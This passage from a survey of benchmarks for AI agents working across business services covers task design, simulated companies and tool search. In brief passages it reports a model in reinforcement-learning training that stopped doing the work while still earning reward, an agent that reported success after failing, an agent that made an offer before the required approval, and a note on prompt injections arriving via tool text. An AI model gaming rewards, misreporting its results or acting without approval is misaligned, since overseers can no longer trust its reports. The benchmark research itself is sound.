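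The filtering also removes requests that depend on changing online data or a follow-up question, which are both common in cross-service work. In the remaining tasks, the agent mostly produces files such as reports, web pages and spreadsheets. EnterpriseClawBench therefore has realistic requests, but it is not a close substitute for testing whether an agent can update a CRM and a calendar.

Zhong and colleagues keep their tasks private because they contain internal business material. *RealClawBench* (2026), by contrast, publishes tasks made from developers' sessions, but leaves out sessions that are unsafe to release. Each task includes a cleaned copy of the original files and an automatic check.

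Two other benchmarks begin with a known solution. For *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (2026), subject experts wrote the constraints, company policies and reference plans of 1,150 tasks. For *AgentOrch* (2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues took 650 automations that already ran across services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. They described what each one does but listed the requirements out of order so that an agent has to work out the sequence. They established the correct behaviour by running each original automation with several sets of inputs, through real connections to the services.

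### The fire-drill task

The AutomationBench fire-drill task shows how a simple errand is made harder. The user says the facilities team has just sent information about a fire drill, and asks the agent to add it to the February section of the Facilities project in Asana. The agent should first check a spreadsheet for rules on which emails to act on, then take the details from the team's latest unread email about a fire drill. Finally, it should notify the Slack channel #ops-updates.

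Six emails could look relevant:

| Sent | Sender | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 26, 10:00 | Facilities | Earlier email | Already read |
| Jan 28, 09:15 | Facilities | February fire drill | Correct |
| Jan 28, 10:00 | Facilities | Annual safety audit | Wrong subject |
| Jan 28, 11:00 | Maintenance | Fire-drill "Annex" | Wrong team |
| Jan 29, 08:00 | Facilities | Fire-drill "March Preview" | Draft |
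| Jan 29, 09:00 | Facilities | Fire-drill "Original" | Superseded |

*Irrelevant records* are mixed in with the useful ones: 30 emails in the inbox, 15 rows in the policy sheet and 20 old messages in #ops-updates. They give the agent more to read, but a good search can exclude most of them.

*Near-duplicate names* are harder to filter out. The correct task is called "Monthly Fire Drill Checklist – February", but three of the wrong emails would lead to tasks whose names also begin with "Monthly Fire Drill Checklist", so searching for that phrase is not enough to identify the right email. Similarly, the user asked for #ops-updates, but Slack also has a #facilities-general channel, which looks like a natural place to announce a fire drill.

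Drafts and superseded messages match the user's description better than the correct email does. For example, the latest unread fire-drill email from the facilities team is dated January 29 at 09:00, and only the word "SUPERSEDED" in its text shows that the agent should not use it.

*Key facts appear only after another call.* One endpoint searches the inbox and another returns the full text of an email. The warnings, the due date of February 18 and the tag "Compliance" are in that text. The agent also has to get the identifier of the February section from Asana. If it acts on the search results alone, it may create a valid task from the wrong email.

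*An overriding rule* replaces the obvious choice. The user refers to the "latest unread email", but the policy sheet rules out the two emails dated after January 28 and requires the agent to use the most recent valid one, so the agent has to choose the January 28 email.

Shepard and Salimans list one more technique, leaving it unclear where information is. They use it in the Meridian task but hardly in this one, because the request gives the identifiers of the spreadsheet and its worksheet.

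### Policies that resemble attacks

Like the Meridian routing email, any company policy reaches the model as text returned by a tool, not written by the user. Prompt injections arrive the same way, so a model that has learned to resist them might ignore a genuine policy. If the user had not mentioned the policy, a grader could not tell whether the model ignored it out of caution or carelessness.

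In the fire-drill request, the user therefore identifies the policy worksheet and tells the agent to read it before creating the task. In the public version of the Meridian request, Shepard and Salimans tell the agent to follow the latest routing guidelines and give it five team addresses. The policy only determines which of these addresses to use, so the agent never has to write to anyone the user has not mentioned. In the scheduling task, the user does not authorize the external partner's email in this way.

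Mentioning the policies makes failures easier to interpret, but it also makes the tasks easier, because the agent knows that a rule exists. A new employee often has to suspect this without being told. The question about Dovewood's service credit better tests whether the agent looks for information it hasn't been told about, because nothing in the question points to the salesperson's promise on a recorded call.

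### Low scores by construction

If a team makes tasks harder until current models fail, the first scores will be low regardless of the models' general ability. AutomationBench's best result in April 2026 was 9.9%. That figure depends on how hard Shepard and Salimans chose to make the tasks, so it doesn't show that agents could handle only a tenth of office work.

Hardening can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each solve 30% of a set of draft tasks, and which tasks one solves is unrelated to which the other solves. If the team discards every task the first model solves, that model will score close to zero on the rest, while the second will still score about 30%. AutomationBench's results suggest that this risk is real, since Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost equal scores, but each failed about 70% of the tasks the other solved.

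The bias is probably smaller than in this example, because Shepard and Salimans revised easy tasks instead of discarding them. They also used models from three companies to write the tasks. But they don't name the models whose failures they used to make the tasks harder, so outsiders can't estimate which models this put at a disadvantage. A model might also benefit from tasks written by a closely related model, and Shepard and Salimans acknowledge that synthetic data carries some risk of bias between models.

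Later results show that most of the tasks can be solved. By December 2026, the best models on Zapier's leaderboard had reached 68% in marketing and operations, though only 43% in human resources. A task still counts as passed only if every assertion passes. Corrections to the benchmark may explain some of the increase, since the leaderboard now uses version 1.0.6. Even so, the tasks were much less difficult for the December models than for those of spring 2026.

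### Realism and solvability

Shepard and Salimans concede that some synthetic tasks may be unrealistic or impossible, and that they inspected only samples by hand. In the fire-drill task, the superseded email, whose version of the checklist is called "Original", arrived a day after the email that the agent should use. In most offices, the superseded message would be the older one.

The standing instructions are also somewhat artificial. Shepard and Salimans tell the agent to list only the items it acted on and not to mention those it skipped, but a manager might well want to know that the agent had ignored two later emails about the drill.

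Testing whether a task is solvable is easier than testing whether it is realistic. The *CRM-Agent-Bench* team confirmed that each task's reference solution reaches the required result from a fresh environment. Shepard and Salimans gave models hints about which endpoints to call, and even small models then solved most tasks. Neither check proves that a task is fair, because the person who writes a reference solution knows which email is correct, and an ambiguous policy can still have a working solution.

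Tasks can also break after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a continuous audit for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. When someone proposes a change to a task, maintainers can rerun the reference solution and have an agent review the instructions and earlier attempts. The agent may propose repairs, but a maintainer has to approve them.

Training a model on the tasks can also reveal faults. Prime Intellect's *How Zapier Turned AutomationBench Into a Continuous Agent Improvement Loop* describes a reinforcement-learning run, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The model almost stopped calling the services but kept earning the same reward without doing the work, so Zapier corrected the reward before releasing the benchmark. Guardrails may have contributed, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. *Occamy-1.0* (2026),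 which reports a model's results on the public tasks, uses scoring that gives no credit for checks that pass without any action.

### Private tasks and commercial interests

AutomationBench has 600 public tasks, 100 for each domain, but Zapier ranks models on a separate private set. Developers can inspect the public tasks and train on them without seeing the answers to the official test. The private set had 657 tasks and nearly 12,000 assertions when Artificial Analysis ran it in July 2026, or about 18 per task. The two example tasks in the AutomationBench paper have 11 assertions each.

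Private tasks reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answers, but developers can still use the public tasks to practise for the private test because both sets began with similar kinds of tasks. Shepard and Salimans tried to limit this advantage by using additional techniques to make the private tasks harder. They haven't disclosed these techniques, which protects the test but prevents outsiders from judging whether the extra difficulty is realistic.

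Many of the organisations behind these benchmarks sell related products. Workato, whose staff co-wrote AgentOrch, and Zapier both connect business applications. Salesforce, which produced CRM-Agent-Bench, sells a CRM, and ServiceNow, which produced EnterpriseOps-Gym, sells software for company workflows. Prime Intellect's account of AutomationBench also promotes the company's training service. These companies know the workflows well, but they benefit if customers see automation across services as valuable and difficult. Shepard and Salimans report that models usually score higher with Zapier's tool descriptions than with ordinary APIs, which favours Zapier's product.

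Zapier also has a reason to want accurate scores. Clifton says the company first built the benchmark to choose models for its own services, and a misleading ranking would have led it to choose badly. Anyone can inspect the code and public tasks, and Zapier grades attempts with fixed assertions, so it cannot favour a model at that stage.

Artificial Analysis provides a partial outside check on Zapier's ranking. In late 2026, its *AutomationBench-AA* ranked Gemini 4 Neon first, at 79.3%, on a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly completed tasks. Gemini 4 Neon also led four of the six domains on Zapier's leaderboard. But Artificial Analysis partnered with Zapier and used its tasks and assertions, so the results can't show whether the private tasks are realistic or fair.

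## How the simulated company is built

A cross-service task needs a simulated company to run in. For the Meridian task, the CRM, spreadsheets, inbox and support records must all describe the same customers, and the agent's changes must persist until a program checks them. Some benchmarks supply a few invented records for each task, while others simulate a whole workplace with months of history.

### What the environment must provide

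Each service has to keep its data between calls, whereas a basic function-calling item needs no stored data. For example, if the agent renames a Zoom meeting, its next search should return the new title.

Records in different services also have to refer consistently to the same people and deals. A language model can write a plausible CRM and a plausible inbox, but the two may accidentally name different managers for the same account. The agent cannot tell such an accident from a deliberate contradiction, like the two tiers for Meridian Corp. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore started from employee profiles when they built EnterpriseBench. They matched each piece of data to an employee with suitable skills and experience, for instance a resolved complaint to a member of the support staff, and had GPT-4o rewrite the data to fit the company. The finished company has 30,195 CRM entries, 1,260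 entries in its personnel system and 24 policy documents.

Every run has to start from the same records, or a difference between two models' scores may come from the data. Runs also must not affect one another. In Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues copy a template into a fresh set of database tables for each run, direct all the agent's calls to that set, and delete it after grading. Many agents can then work at the same time without seeing one another's changes.

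### Live, simulated, copied and self-hosted services

*Live services* are the most faithful option because the agent works with the actual products. MCPUniverse connects agents to live services. Their data can change from day to day, so the benchmark has to look up the correct answers again when it grades. Live accounts are also hard to reset after each run, and an agent's mistakes may affect real people.

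*Simplified simulations* are programs that store records and imitate a service's endpoints. AutomationBench uses them for 47 services. They need few resources to run and are easy to reuse. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses AutomationBench's customer-support, sales, finance and personnel services in its own simulated workplace. But a simulation has only the behaviour its developers thought to include, and real business software has many rules and quirks that they may not know about.

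*Containerised copies* imitate the real interface more closely. A container is an isolated package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. An Agent-Diff agent can send a message to the usual slack.com address, and the harness redirects the request to a copy of Slack. The agent can therefore use the same code as it would in a real company, except that it writes a placeholder where a password or token belongs, because a proxy handles authentication. Close copies take more work per service, and Agent-Diff has 108 endpoints in four services, compared with about 500 in AutomationBench.

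*Self-hosted software* lets a benchmark use real applications instead of imitations. For SaaS-Bench, Shi and colleagues installed 23 open-source business systems in containers. The agent receives web addresses and login details and works through a browser, as an employee would, without access to the underlying databases or APIs. The systems come without data, so the team used each one's exported database structure and web pages to work out which records a working company would have. They then imported public data or had a language model invent some, and domain experts reviewed the result. Before every task, the benchmark restores all systems to a fixed initial state, with the same software versions and settings.

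An agent recorded Arcturus Digital as an individual customer called Elena Vasquez because of a quirk in the real accounting system. Someone building a simplified simulation would probably not have thought to include that quirk.

Self-hosting has two main drawbacks. Only the vendor can install closed products such as Salesforce, so open-source systems have to replace the ones many companies use. Browser work also makes tasks much longer. Claude Opus 4.6 needed more than 100 steps on 72 of the 74 text-only tasks in SaaS-Bench, and some of those steps were clicks and page loads that an API would have made unnecessary. Although 99 of the 106 tasks involve at least two services, their length comes partly from the interface.

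### How exact a copy has to be

Pysklo and colleagues argue that a copy of an API doesn't have to match the original in everything. As before, f is the real API, r a request and S the current state of the records. Let f̂ be the copy, R the set of all possible requests, and R* the smaller set that the benchmark's tasks use. The copy is good enough if

f(r, S) = f̂(r, S) for every r in R* and every S

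For example, the team can leave Slack reminders out of the copy if no task involves them. The team also leaves out internal effects such as notifications and analytics, because the agent cannot see them.

To test the copies, the team sends identical requests to each endpoint of the real service and the copy, then compares the structure of the responses: field names, data types, pagination, and status and error codes. They also have a language model send the real service faulty requests, with missing fields, invalid parameters or extreme values. This reveals errors that the official documentation doesn't mention, and the team adds them to the copy.

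These tests are weaker than the formal condition. Two search functions can return lists with the same structure but different messages, and the structural test would pass both. R* is also hard to know in advance, because an agent that goes wrong makes requests a correct solution would never need. In one Box task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect files in a "hub", a feature Box added to its API in July 2025. Without documentation, the model tried a different feature, called collections, got empty responses and reported success. Whether an agent recovers from such a mistake depends partly on how well the copy handles the wrong requests.

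### Writes that trigger other writes

A simulation can safely leave out internal effects only if they don't change the records that matter to the task. In many companies they do, because the software reacts to each change by making others. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a free developer version of ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, support requests and staff permissions. The system has more than 4,000 business rules, which respond immediately to changes in a table, and 55 active workflows, which can run through several steps. In one logged example, a single update produced 88 recorded changes across four tables.

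In one example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee. Both require the employee's exact clearance level, so both assignments look allowed. But the first one puts the employee over three items, and a workflow then lowers the employee's clearance by one level. This triggers a second workflow, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee now has, but the agent learns only that its calls succeeded.

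Gupta and colleagues gave agents 50 tasks of this kind, averaging 13 steps, in two settings. In the first, the agent sees only the response to each call. In the second, it sees

o = (response, Δ)

where Δ is a log of every change that followed the call, including those made by workflows. Each entry gives the table, the column, the old value and the new one. The team recorded how often the agent reached its goal, and how often it did so without breaking any of the task's constraints.

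| Model | Response only: goal reached | Response only: no constraint broken | With log: goal reached | With log: no constraint broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Without the log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its goal in 16 tasks but broke a constraint in 14 of them. The log helped every model. With it, the number of tasks completed without breaking a constraint rose from one to seven for GPT-5.1 and from two to 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from late 2025, so current ones would probably score higher, but the results show that a successful response can hide broken constraints.

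Even with the log, the best model broke a constraint or missed its goal in 70% of tasks. An agent sees a log entry only after the damage is done, so it would have to predict the damage to avoid it. In separate tests, the models scored below 30% at predicting the changes an action would cause. Processing logs also doubled Sonnet's cost per task to $3.60, and many companies restrict access to them.

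These effects all happen within ServiceNow, but automations can also connect services. For example, a company might set its CRM to announce every won deal on Slack. An agent that marks a deal as won and then posts its own announcement would create a duplicate, even though each of its calls was correct.

Hidden effects also make it harder to reset the environment. Gupta and colleagues wrote functions that find and delete each task's data after a run. This is less thorough than restoring a saved copy, because the functions could miss a record that a workflow changed in the background.

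### Employees with different access

In EnterpriseBench, every request comes from a particular employee. Vishwakarma and colleagues assign each employee one of six levels and base permissions on the level, the task, the sensitivity of the data and the relationship between departments. For example, everyone can read the company's social platform, but only certain technical teams and their managers can open the code repositories. A language model drafted these rules and human experts checked them. The tools filter their results by the employee's permissions.

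The right answer can therefore depend on who is asking. When an employee asks for the numbers of all urgent tickets they are involved in, the agent has to identify that employee before it searches. Access rights are also another reason an empty search result can mislead. In a company with such rules, the Critical case from the Meridian task might be in a part of the support system that the agent isn't allowed to see.

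### Companies that exist before the task

In many benchmarks, the authors create the records for a single task. Every document is therefore either evidence or a distractor, and the agent never has to deal with the mass of unrelated material that a real company accumulates. In newer benchmarks, the authors build the company first and then look for tasks in it.

Surge AI, which builds environments for training models, created a simulated computer-hardware retailer called CoreCraft. The company has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including orders, products, support tickets and Slack messages, and the agent has 23 tools for using them. Some of the difficulty comes from ordinary limitations of these tools. The order search returns at most ten results, and the knowledge-base search only finds exact strings, so searching for "cooling" finds an article that searching for "cooling fan not starting"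 misses.

In one CoreCraft task, an agent must decide whether a customer can still return a computer. The policy allows returns within 21 days of delivery, but the order record shows only the status "delivered", with no date. Gemini 3 Flash inferred a delivery date of November 5 from digits in the shipment's identifier and drafted an email telling the customer the deadline had passed. The shipment record, available through another tool, listed the date as November 13, so the customer still had time.

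Surge AI also trained the model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks. Its score on new CoreCraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its score on the Tool Decathlon, which uses quite different services, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. Surge AI attributes this transfer to the realism of the environment. However, it only compared the trained model with the untrained one, so a simpler environment might have produced the same gain.

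*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) provides better evidence that a pre-existing company makes a difference. It rebuilds a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's donated records, with identifying details removed and the documents rewritten. Three settings determine what an agent can see: the version of the company's materials, the date, and the "seat", meaning the employee whose job and permissions the agent takes on. In a smaller sample company, for example, a quality employee cannot see an approval before the day it takes effect. The same permissions apply to files and record systems, so the agent can't get around a restriction by switching tools.

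Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on real events at the company. For each task, each expert selected the files they thought an agent would need, as the author of a conventional benchmark might. Hua and Lian then ran three models both on these selections and on all the files the employee could see. An expert's selection typically had nine files, while some employees could see 775.

| | Experts' selection | Everything the employee could see |
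|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read sufficient evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Pass rate once the agent had read it | 82.7% | 84.2% |

The extra files mainly made the right evidence harder to find. They did not seem to confuse agents that had found it. Removing the search also narrowed Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6, from 14.2 percentage points in the full company to 7.7 with the selected files. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate on a task by an average of 6.6 points.

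The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only eight tasks from one company. The 95% interval for the difference in pass rates runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points. In one task, which involved defending a validation, agents did clearly worse with the selected files, perhaps because the experts had left out related records that helped to explain the evidence. Still, the experiment suggests that a small, task-specific set of records can make agents look better at office work than they are.

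In AutoBuddy, Chen and colleagues give the agent access to one employee's workspace on one day and leave it to find the outstanding tasks among emails, chats, documents and business records. A program first generates the company's history as a graph of dated facts, covering who held which job, who had access to what, and which events took place. A language model then writes the documents. The program rejects the whole company if it cannot link a document that a task relies on to a specific revision and its underlying data.

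The graph also lets the program compute the correct outcomes. In one example, a research lab has to choose among three models, and its rule allows comparisons only between models trained on the same data. The second model has the lowest error but was trained on more data, so the correct choice is the first model. The agent can see the results and the rule, but not the correct choice.

The main test covers six months of company history and 120 tasks for 44 employees. The history is consistent, but people's requests can still seem to conflict. In one case, a colleague emails an employee asking them to send all unsent invoices of at least 1,500, whatever their due date. On the same day, the colleague asks them in a chat message to send the overdue ones. Chen and colleagues intended these as separate tasks. GPT-6 Luna treated them as conflicting rules, asked which one applied and sent nothing,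 so it got no credit for either. A careful employee might have asked the same question, and in a real office someone would probably have answered.

### Colleagues who reply

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) gives an agent a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat, a calendar and files. Across the 100 tasks, language models play 482 colleagues, each with a role, some authority and their own goals. They answer the agent, and can refuse its requests, withhold information or put pressure on it.

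In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station and has to rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaces a local show. It must not offer the show's advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. In two of three attempts, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 made the offer before it had that agreement. In one of those attempts, the advertiser replied as if the slot were available, and the agent's later correction could not undo the offer. An environment without replies could record that the agent sent the wrong email, but not what the recipient did next.

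Barres et al. limit when the simulated colleagues can act, because runs would be hard to compare if colleagues acted freely. A colleague gets a turn only when the agent does something that reaches them or when the task's script calls for it. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, however long the model needs, so a slow server cannot cause a missed deadline. The script fixes the wording of about a third of the messages that colleagues send unprompted, and the models write the rest.

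The team discards any run in which a scripted event did not happen as written, for instance because a simulated colleague changed a fixed line. In a separate study of 810 runs, it discarded three for faults on the colleagues' side. It also checked the colleagues' behaviour against rules that the models playing them never see. In 23 of the 798 graded runs, a colleague broke a rule in a way that could have affected the result, but excluding them changed no agent's success rate by more than 0.6 points.

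The same study tested whether the model playing the colleagues affects agents' success rates. Three agents each worked with colleagues played by three different models, and no agent's success rate changed significantly, but the test could have missed a real effect of several points. Kimi K3.1 solved 28.9% of tasks with the usual colleagues and 14.4% with colleagues played by Kimi K3.1 itself. That drop could be chance, because its score had varied almost as much between two sets of runs with the same colleagues.

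These checks show that the simulated colleagues usually follow their scripts, but not that they behave like real people, so the team relied on human judgement to assess realism. Reviewers found the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews, and professionals who worked through some of the days rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average. Barres et al. acknowledge that the simulated colleagues may be more patient and cooperative than real ones.

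Adding colleagues to the simulated company reveals a weakness that record-keeping tasks may not show. Agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could satisfy on their own, but only 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people. Astra 6.2, the best agent, solved 68.2% of tasks in a single attempt and 50% in all three attempts.

### Conditions that are often missing

Real services limit how many requests a user can make in a given time, and Agent-Diff's copies include the responses those services give when a user exceeds the limit. But agents waited before retrying in only 0.3% of the runs that Pysklo and colleagues analysed, so the limits probably had little effect on the scores.

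Outages differ from the error messages that Agent-Diff reproduces, because a service can fail even when the agent's request is correct. Surge AI complains that tools never fail in many training environments, but the examples it has published from CoreCraft show incomplete or truncated results rather than outages.

Partial writes would be an especially useful test of cross-service work. Within one database, a program can usually cancel a group of changes if one fails, but no such protection covers a CRM and an email service together. In the Meridian task, the deal could be marked Closed Won while the notice remains unsent. The email service could also send the notice but fail before confirming it, and an agent that retries would then send a second copy. A simulation could produce this second failure by saving a record and returning an error.

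WorkWorlds leaves out other people's edits because Hua and Lian wanted a clean comparison. The simulated colleagues in CoworkerBench can act during the day, but only in response to the agent or the script. Chen et al. also cite ARE, a platform that simulates events independent of the agent.

AutoBuddy shows why concurrent edits are difficult to include. An agent carries out all of an employee's tasks for the day in the same workspace, so one task can change records that another depends on, and the second task's precomputed answer may then be wrong. If the agent fails such a task, Chen and colleagues exclude it from the score. They excluded as many as seven tasks in a run. In an office, the employee would still have to deal with the changed records.

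## How agents find and call tools across services

An agent can read and change a simulated company's records only through its tools. When a task combines a CRM, a document store and a chat tool, the agent has more tools to choose from, and many of them look alike.

### Long catalogues and similar names

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the simulated software firm of TheAgentCompany so that agents could use tools instead of a browser. It turned every API endpoint of the firm's chat service and of GitLab, where the firm keeps its code, into a separate tool, which gave 520 tools for chat and 1,085 for GitLab. It also added Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, with 16,837 tools. Together, the tool descriptions were too long for the context window (the text a model can read at once) of any model at the time. In 2025, OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools and advised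 developers to offer fewer than 20, according to Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for offering tools to a model. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools through MCP. Microsoft surveyed 1,470 of these servers and found 775 tools whose names collided with those of tools on other servers. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers, `get_user` on 11 and `send_message` on nine. MCP had no formal way to record which server a name belonged to, so the software between the model and the servers had to handle collisions. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents stops with an error, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name.

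An agent can run the wrong tool even when tool names have prefixes. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a fault in the code editor Cursor that occurs when two servers offer a tool with the same name, such as `send_email`. Cursor added prefixes, but it always ran whichever tool came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. In a cross-service benchmark, such a fault would lower the model's score, although the harness caused it.

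Tools with different names can also do nearly the same thing. *MCP-Flow* (2025) reports that leading agents choose well between tools with clearly different purposes but struggle with similar ones. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues examined tasks that GPT-4.1 solved when it had only the tools it needed but failed when it had to search for them. In a third of these failures, the model used a tool that only looked relevant. In one task, it had to send a direct message but first found a tool for posting to a channel, so it posted there and tagged the person. In half of the failures, it found the right tools but did not follow all the instructions, for example deleting only some of the repositories it was told to delete. The team suspects that the longer context from searching made the instructions harder to follow.

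It is often hard to tell from the wording of a request which tools it requires. An agent that has to "fix a broken app" on Azure may need a tool called `list_managed_identities`. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues used the task description as a search query, the top 20 results contained 16.2% of the necessary tools. GPT-4.1, which wrote its own queries as it worked, found 44.9%. Even a perfect search over tools would not show where a company keeps a particular fact. The Meridian routing policy, for example, is in an email, and an agent could not learn that from the description of an email endpoint.

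### How an agent reaches a service

In the simplest arrangement, the harness puts every tool's schema (its name, description and arguments) in the prompt. The model doesn't have to search for tools, but it has to process the whole list at every turn.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2027), in *OfficePrism*, measured the effect of giving agents a longer list of tools. Their benchmark has 420 office tasks in Chinese, each confined to one business function, such as finance or personnel. On a separate set of 150 tasks, they expanded the list from the tools for one function to those for all seven, or from 158 tools to 898, although no task needed the extra ones. With every tool's schema in the prompt, average token use rose from 294,000 to 1,144,000 per task (a token is a word or part of a word), and the pass rate fell by 5.1 points. When agents searched for tools instead, token use rose only from 206,000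 to 237,000 per task, and the pass rate fell by 3.1 points.

*Search followed by execution.* An AutomationBench agent starts with just two tools, Search and Execute. In the scheduling task, it might search for "update zoom meeting". Search ranks the descriptions of about 500 endpoints with BM25, a standard formula that favours texts containing the query's rarer words, and returns the best five. The agent then passes a method, an address and some data to Execute:

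```
method: PATCH
url:    <zoom>/v2/meetings/{meetingId}
body:   {"topic": "[RESCHEDULED] ..."}
```

Execute changes the simulated Zoom record or returns an error, for example if a required field is missing. The agent must find the calendar, spreadsheet and Slack endpoints the same way. It may take up to 50 steps and make several calls in each. Shepard and Salimans report that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 12.6 steps and 29.8 calls per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 21.8 steps and 35.4 calls.

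BM25 matches words, so it can miss an endpoint whose description uses a synonym. TheMCPCompany's search instead turns the query and each tool description into vectors, q and t, and ranks the tools by

cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖)

which is high when the texts have similar meanings. Search results can also help an agent plan. In one task, the agent found a messaging tool, saw that it required a username, and searched for a tool that could look one up. Stronger models such as GPT-5 often did this, but GPT-4.1 tended to notice a missing prerequisite only after a call had failed.

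MCP standardises the format of tools, but their number and quality depend on each server's developers. A harness can put an MCP server's tools in the prompt or make the agent search for them. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) favours MCP over a command line for access control, because a company can set permissions for each tool and user. In Microsoft's survey, however, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of the 5,983 results that servers returned without an error flag contained an error. An agent that relied on the flag would have treated those calls as successful.

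Live MCP servers are also hard to use in a benchmark. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) started with 5,588 server configurations but kept only 70 servers, with 527 tools, after excluding those that required a key from the provider. Commercial CRMs and chat services normally require a key, so this filter removes many of the services that cross-service tasks need.

In Agent-Diff, the agent writes short programs that send requests directly to a service's API. It can update dozens of records in one loop, or save a long response to a file and extract the few lines it needs. But it has no list of tools, so it must already know the endpoints, read about them or find them by trial and error.

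An agent can also work through a browser, as in SaaS-Bench. This takes more steps but lets the agent use functions that have no API. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that most screen-based agents became more accurate and needed fewer steps when they also had MCP tools.

### The same tasks with different tools

Shepard and Salimans ran AutomationBench with three sets of tools. The default set has ordinary API schemas. The second has descriptions based on the actions in Zapier's product. With the third, the agent doesn't search for tools and is given only the Zapier tools that the task requires.

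| Model | Ordinary APIs | Zapier's tools | Only the necessary Zapier tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 3.8% |

These figures date from April 2026, and newer models have since surpassed both. Haiku's gain from Zapier's descriptions alone was within the usual run-to-run variation of about one point. Easier tools raised Gemini's score by about half, but even with exactly the right tools it failed 86% of the tasks, so most of its failures had another cause.

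The hints that Shepard and Salimans used to check that tasks were solvable helped much more than the set of necessary tools did. With the hints, small models such as Haiku scored around 80–100%. The set of necessary tools already shows which services matter, so the hints probably helped more because they included part of the plan, such as checking the inbox before sending an announcement.

TheMCPCompany makes a similar comparison on 175 tasks, with models from 2025. The agents used a browser, searched the whole tool catalogue, or received only the tools they needed.

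| Model | Browser | Tool search | Only the necessary tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| o3 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.6% | 22.9% | 38.9% |

Having to search for tools lowered GPT-5's score by only about two points, but it lowered GPT-5-mini's by 16, so the smaller model did worse than it had with a browser. Current models probably search at least as well as GPT-5, so finding a tool should now be a smaller obstacle than these averages suggest. On Azure, finding tools was also not enough to complete many of the tasks. GPT-5 completed nine of ten tasks that required one specific action, such as deleting a resource, but only one of seven that required it to repair or extend a working system. When one solution failed, the models often didn't try another.

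In OfficePrism, Liu and colleagues compared tool search with a full list of tool schemas for ten models in each of five harnesses. Agents scored higher with search in 30 of the 50 matched comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in 19. The median change was a gain of 1.1 points, and the range was from a loss of 9.6 points to a gain of 11.2. Agents took more steps with search in all 50 comparisons.

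The appendix's claim that search is "significantly" better is too strong. If both interfaces were equally good and the comparisons were independent, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 19 would occur about 15% of the time. The comparisons are not independent, because they share models and tasks, and the team ran each configuration only once. When candidates for the last 120 tasks were otherwise tied, the team chose those that suited search. For catalogues of this size, the evidence does not show that either interface is better in general. The case for search is stronger with many services, where the full list uses many more tokens.

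### What documentation adds

Pysklo and colleagues tested whether agents that write code do better when the prompt includes API documentation. Nine models attempted Agent-Diff's tasks three times in each of three conditions. In the baseline, the prompt contained only the service's name, its web address and general instructions. The second condition added that service's documentation, and the third included the documentation for all four services, about 22,300 tokens. The third condition is the closest to cross-service work because the agent has to find the relevant documentation, but each task still needs only one service.

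The average pass rate rose by 7.0 points when agents had the relevant documentation and by 6.8 when they had documentation for all four services. The average score, which gives credit for each correct result unless the agent causes unwanted side effects, rose by only 2.4 and 0.2 points, and neither change was statistically significant. Pysklo and colleagues suggest that documentation helps agents finish simple tasks but does less for complex ones. In the project tracker Linear, the relevant documentation raised the score by 1.7 points, while documentation for all four services lowered it by 4.0, and the extra pages may have distracted the agents.

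Documentation helped most when the API was new. Box introduced its hubs after the training data of most of these models ended. With the relevant documentation, scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks that used hubs and by 3.4 on other Box tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 and Devstral each gained about 31 points on the hub tasks and nothing on the others. An agent that does well without documentation may therefore be relying on what it learned about Slack or Google Calendar in training, which would not help it with a company's internal software.

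### Curated tools or direct access

Developers disagree about whether agents need a curated set of tools. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues argue in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) that a command line and direct access to the API are enough for most business tasks. They used 729 tasks: 330 in ServiceNow, 192 in GitLab and 207 in ERPNext, an open-source system for business administration. They tested each of four models as an agent with the tools of a publicly available MCP server, as one that used a browser, and as one that wrote commands in a terminal. With the two Claude models, they also tested an agent with a single tool that could send any request to the API.

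| Model | MCP server's tools | Browser | Terminal | Single API tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 79.9% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
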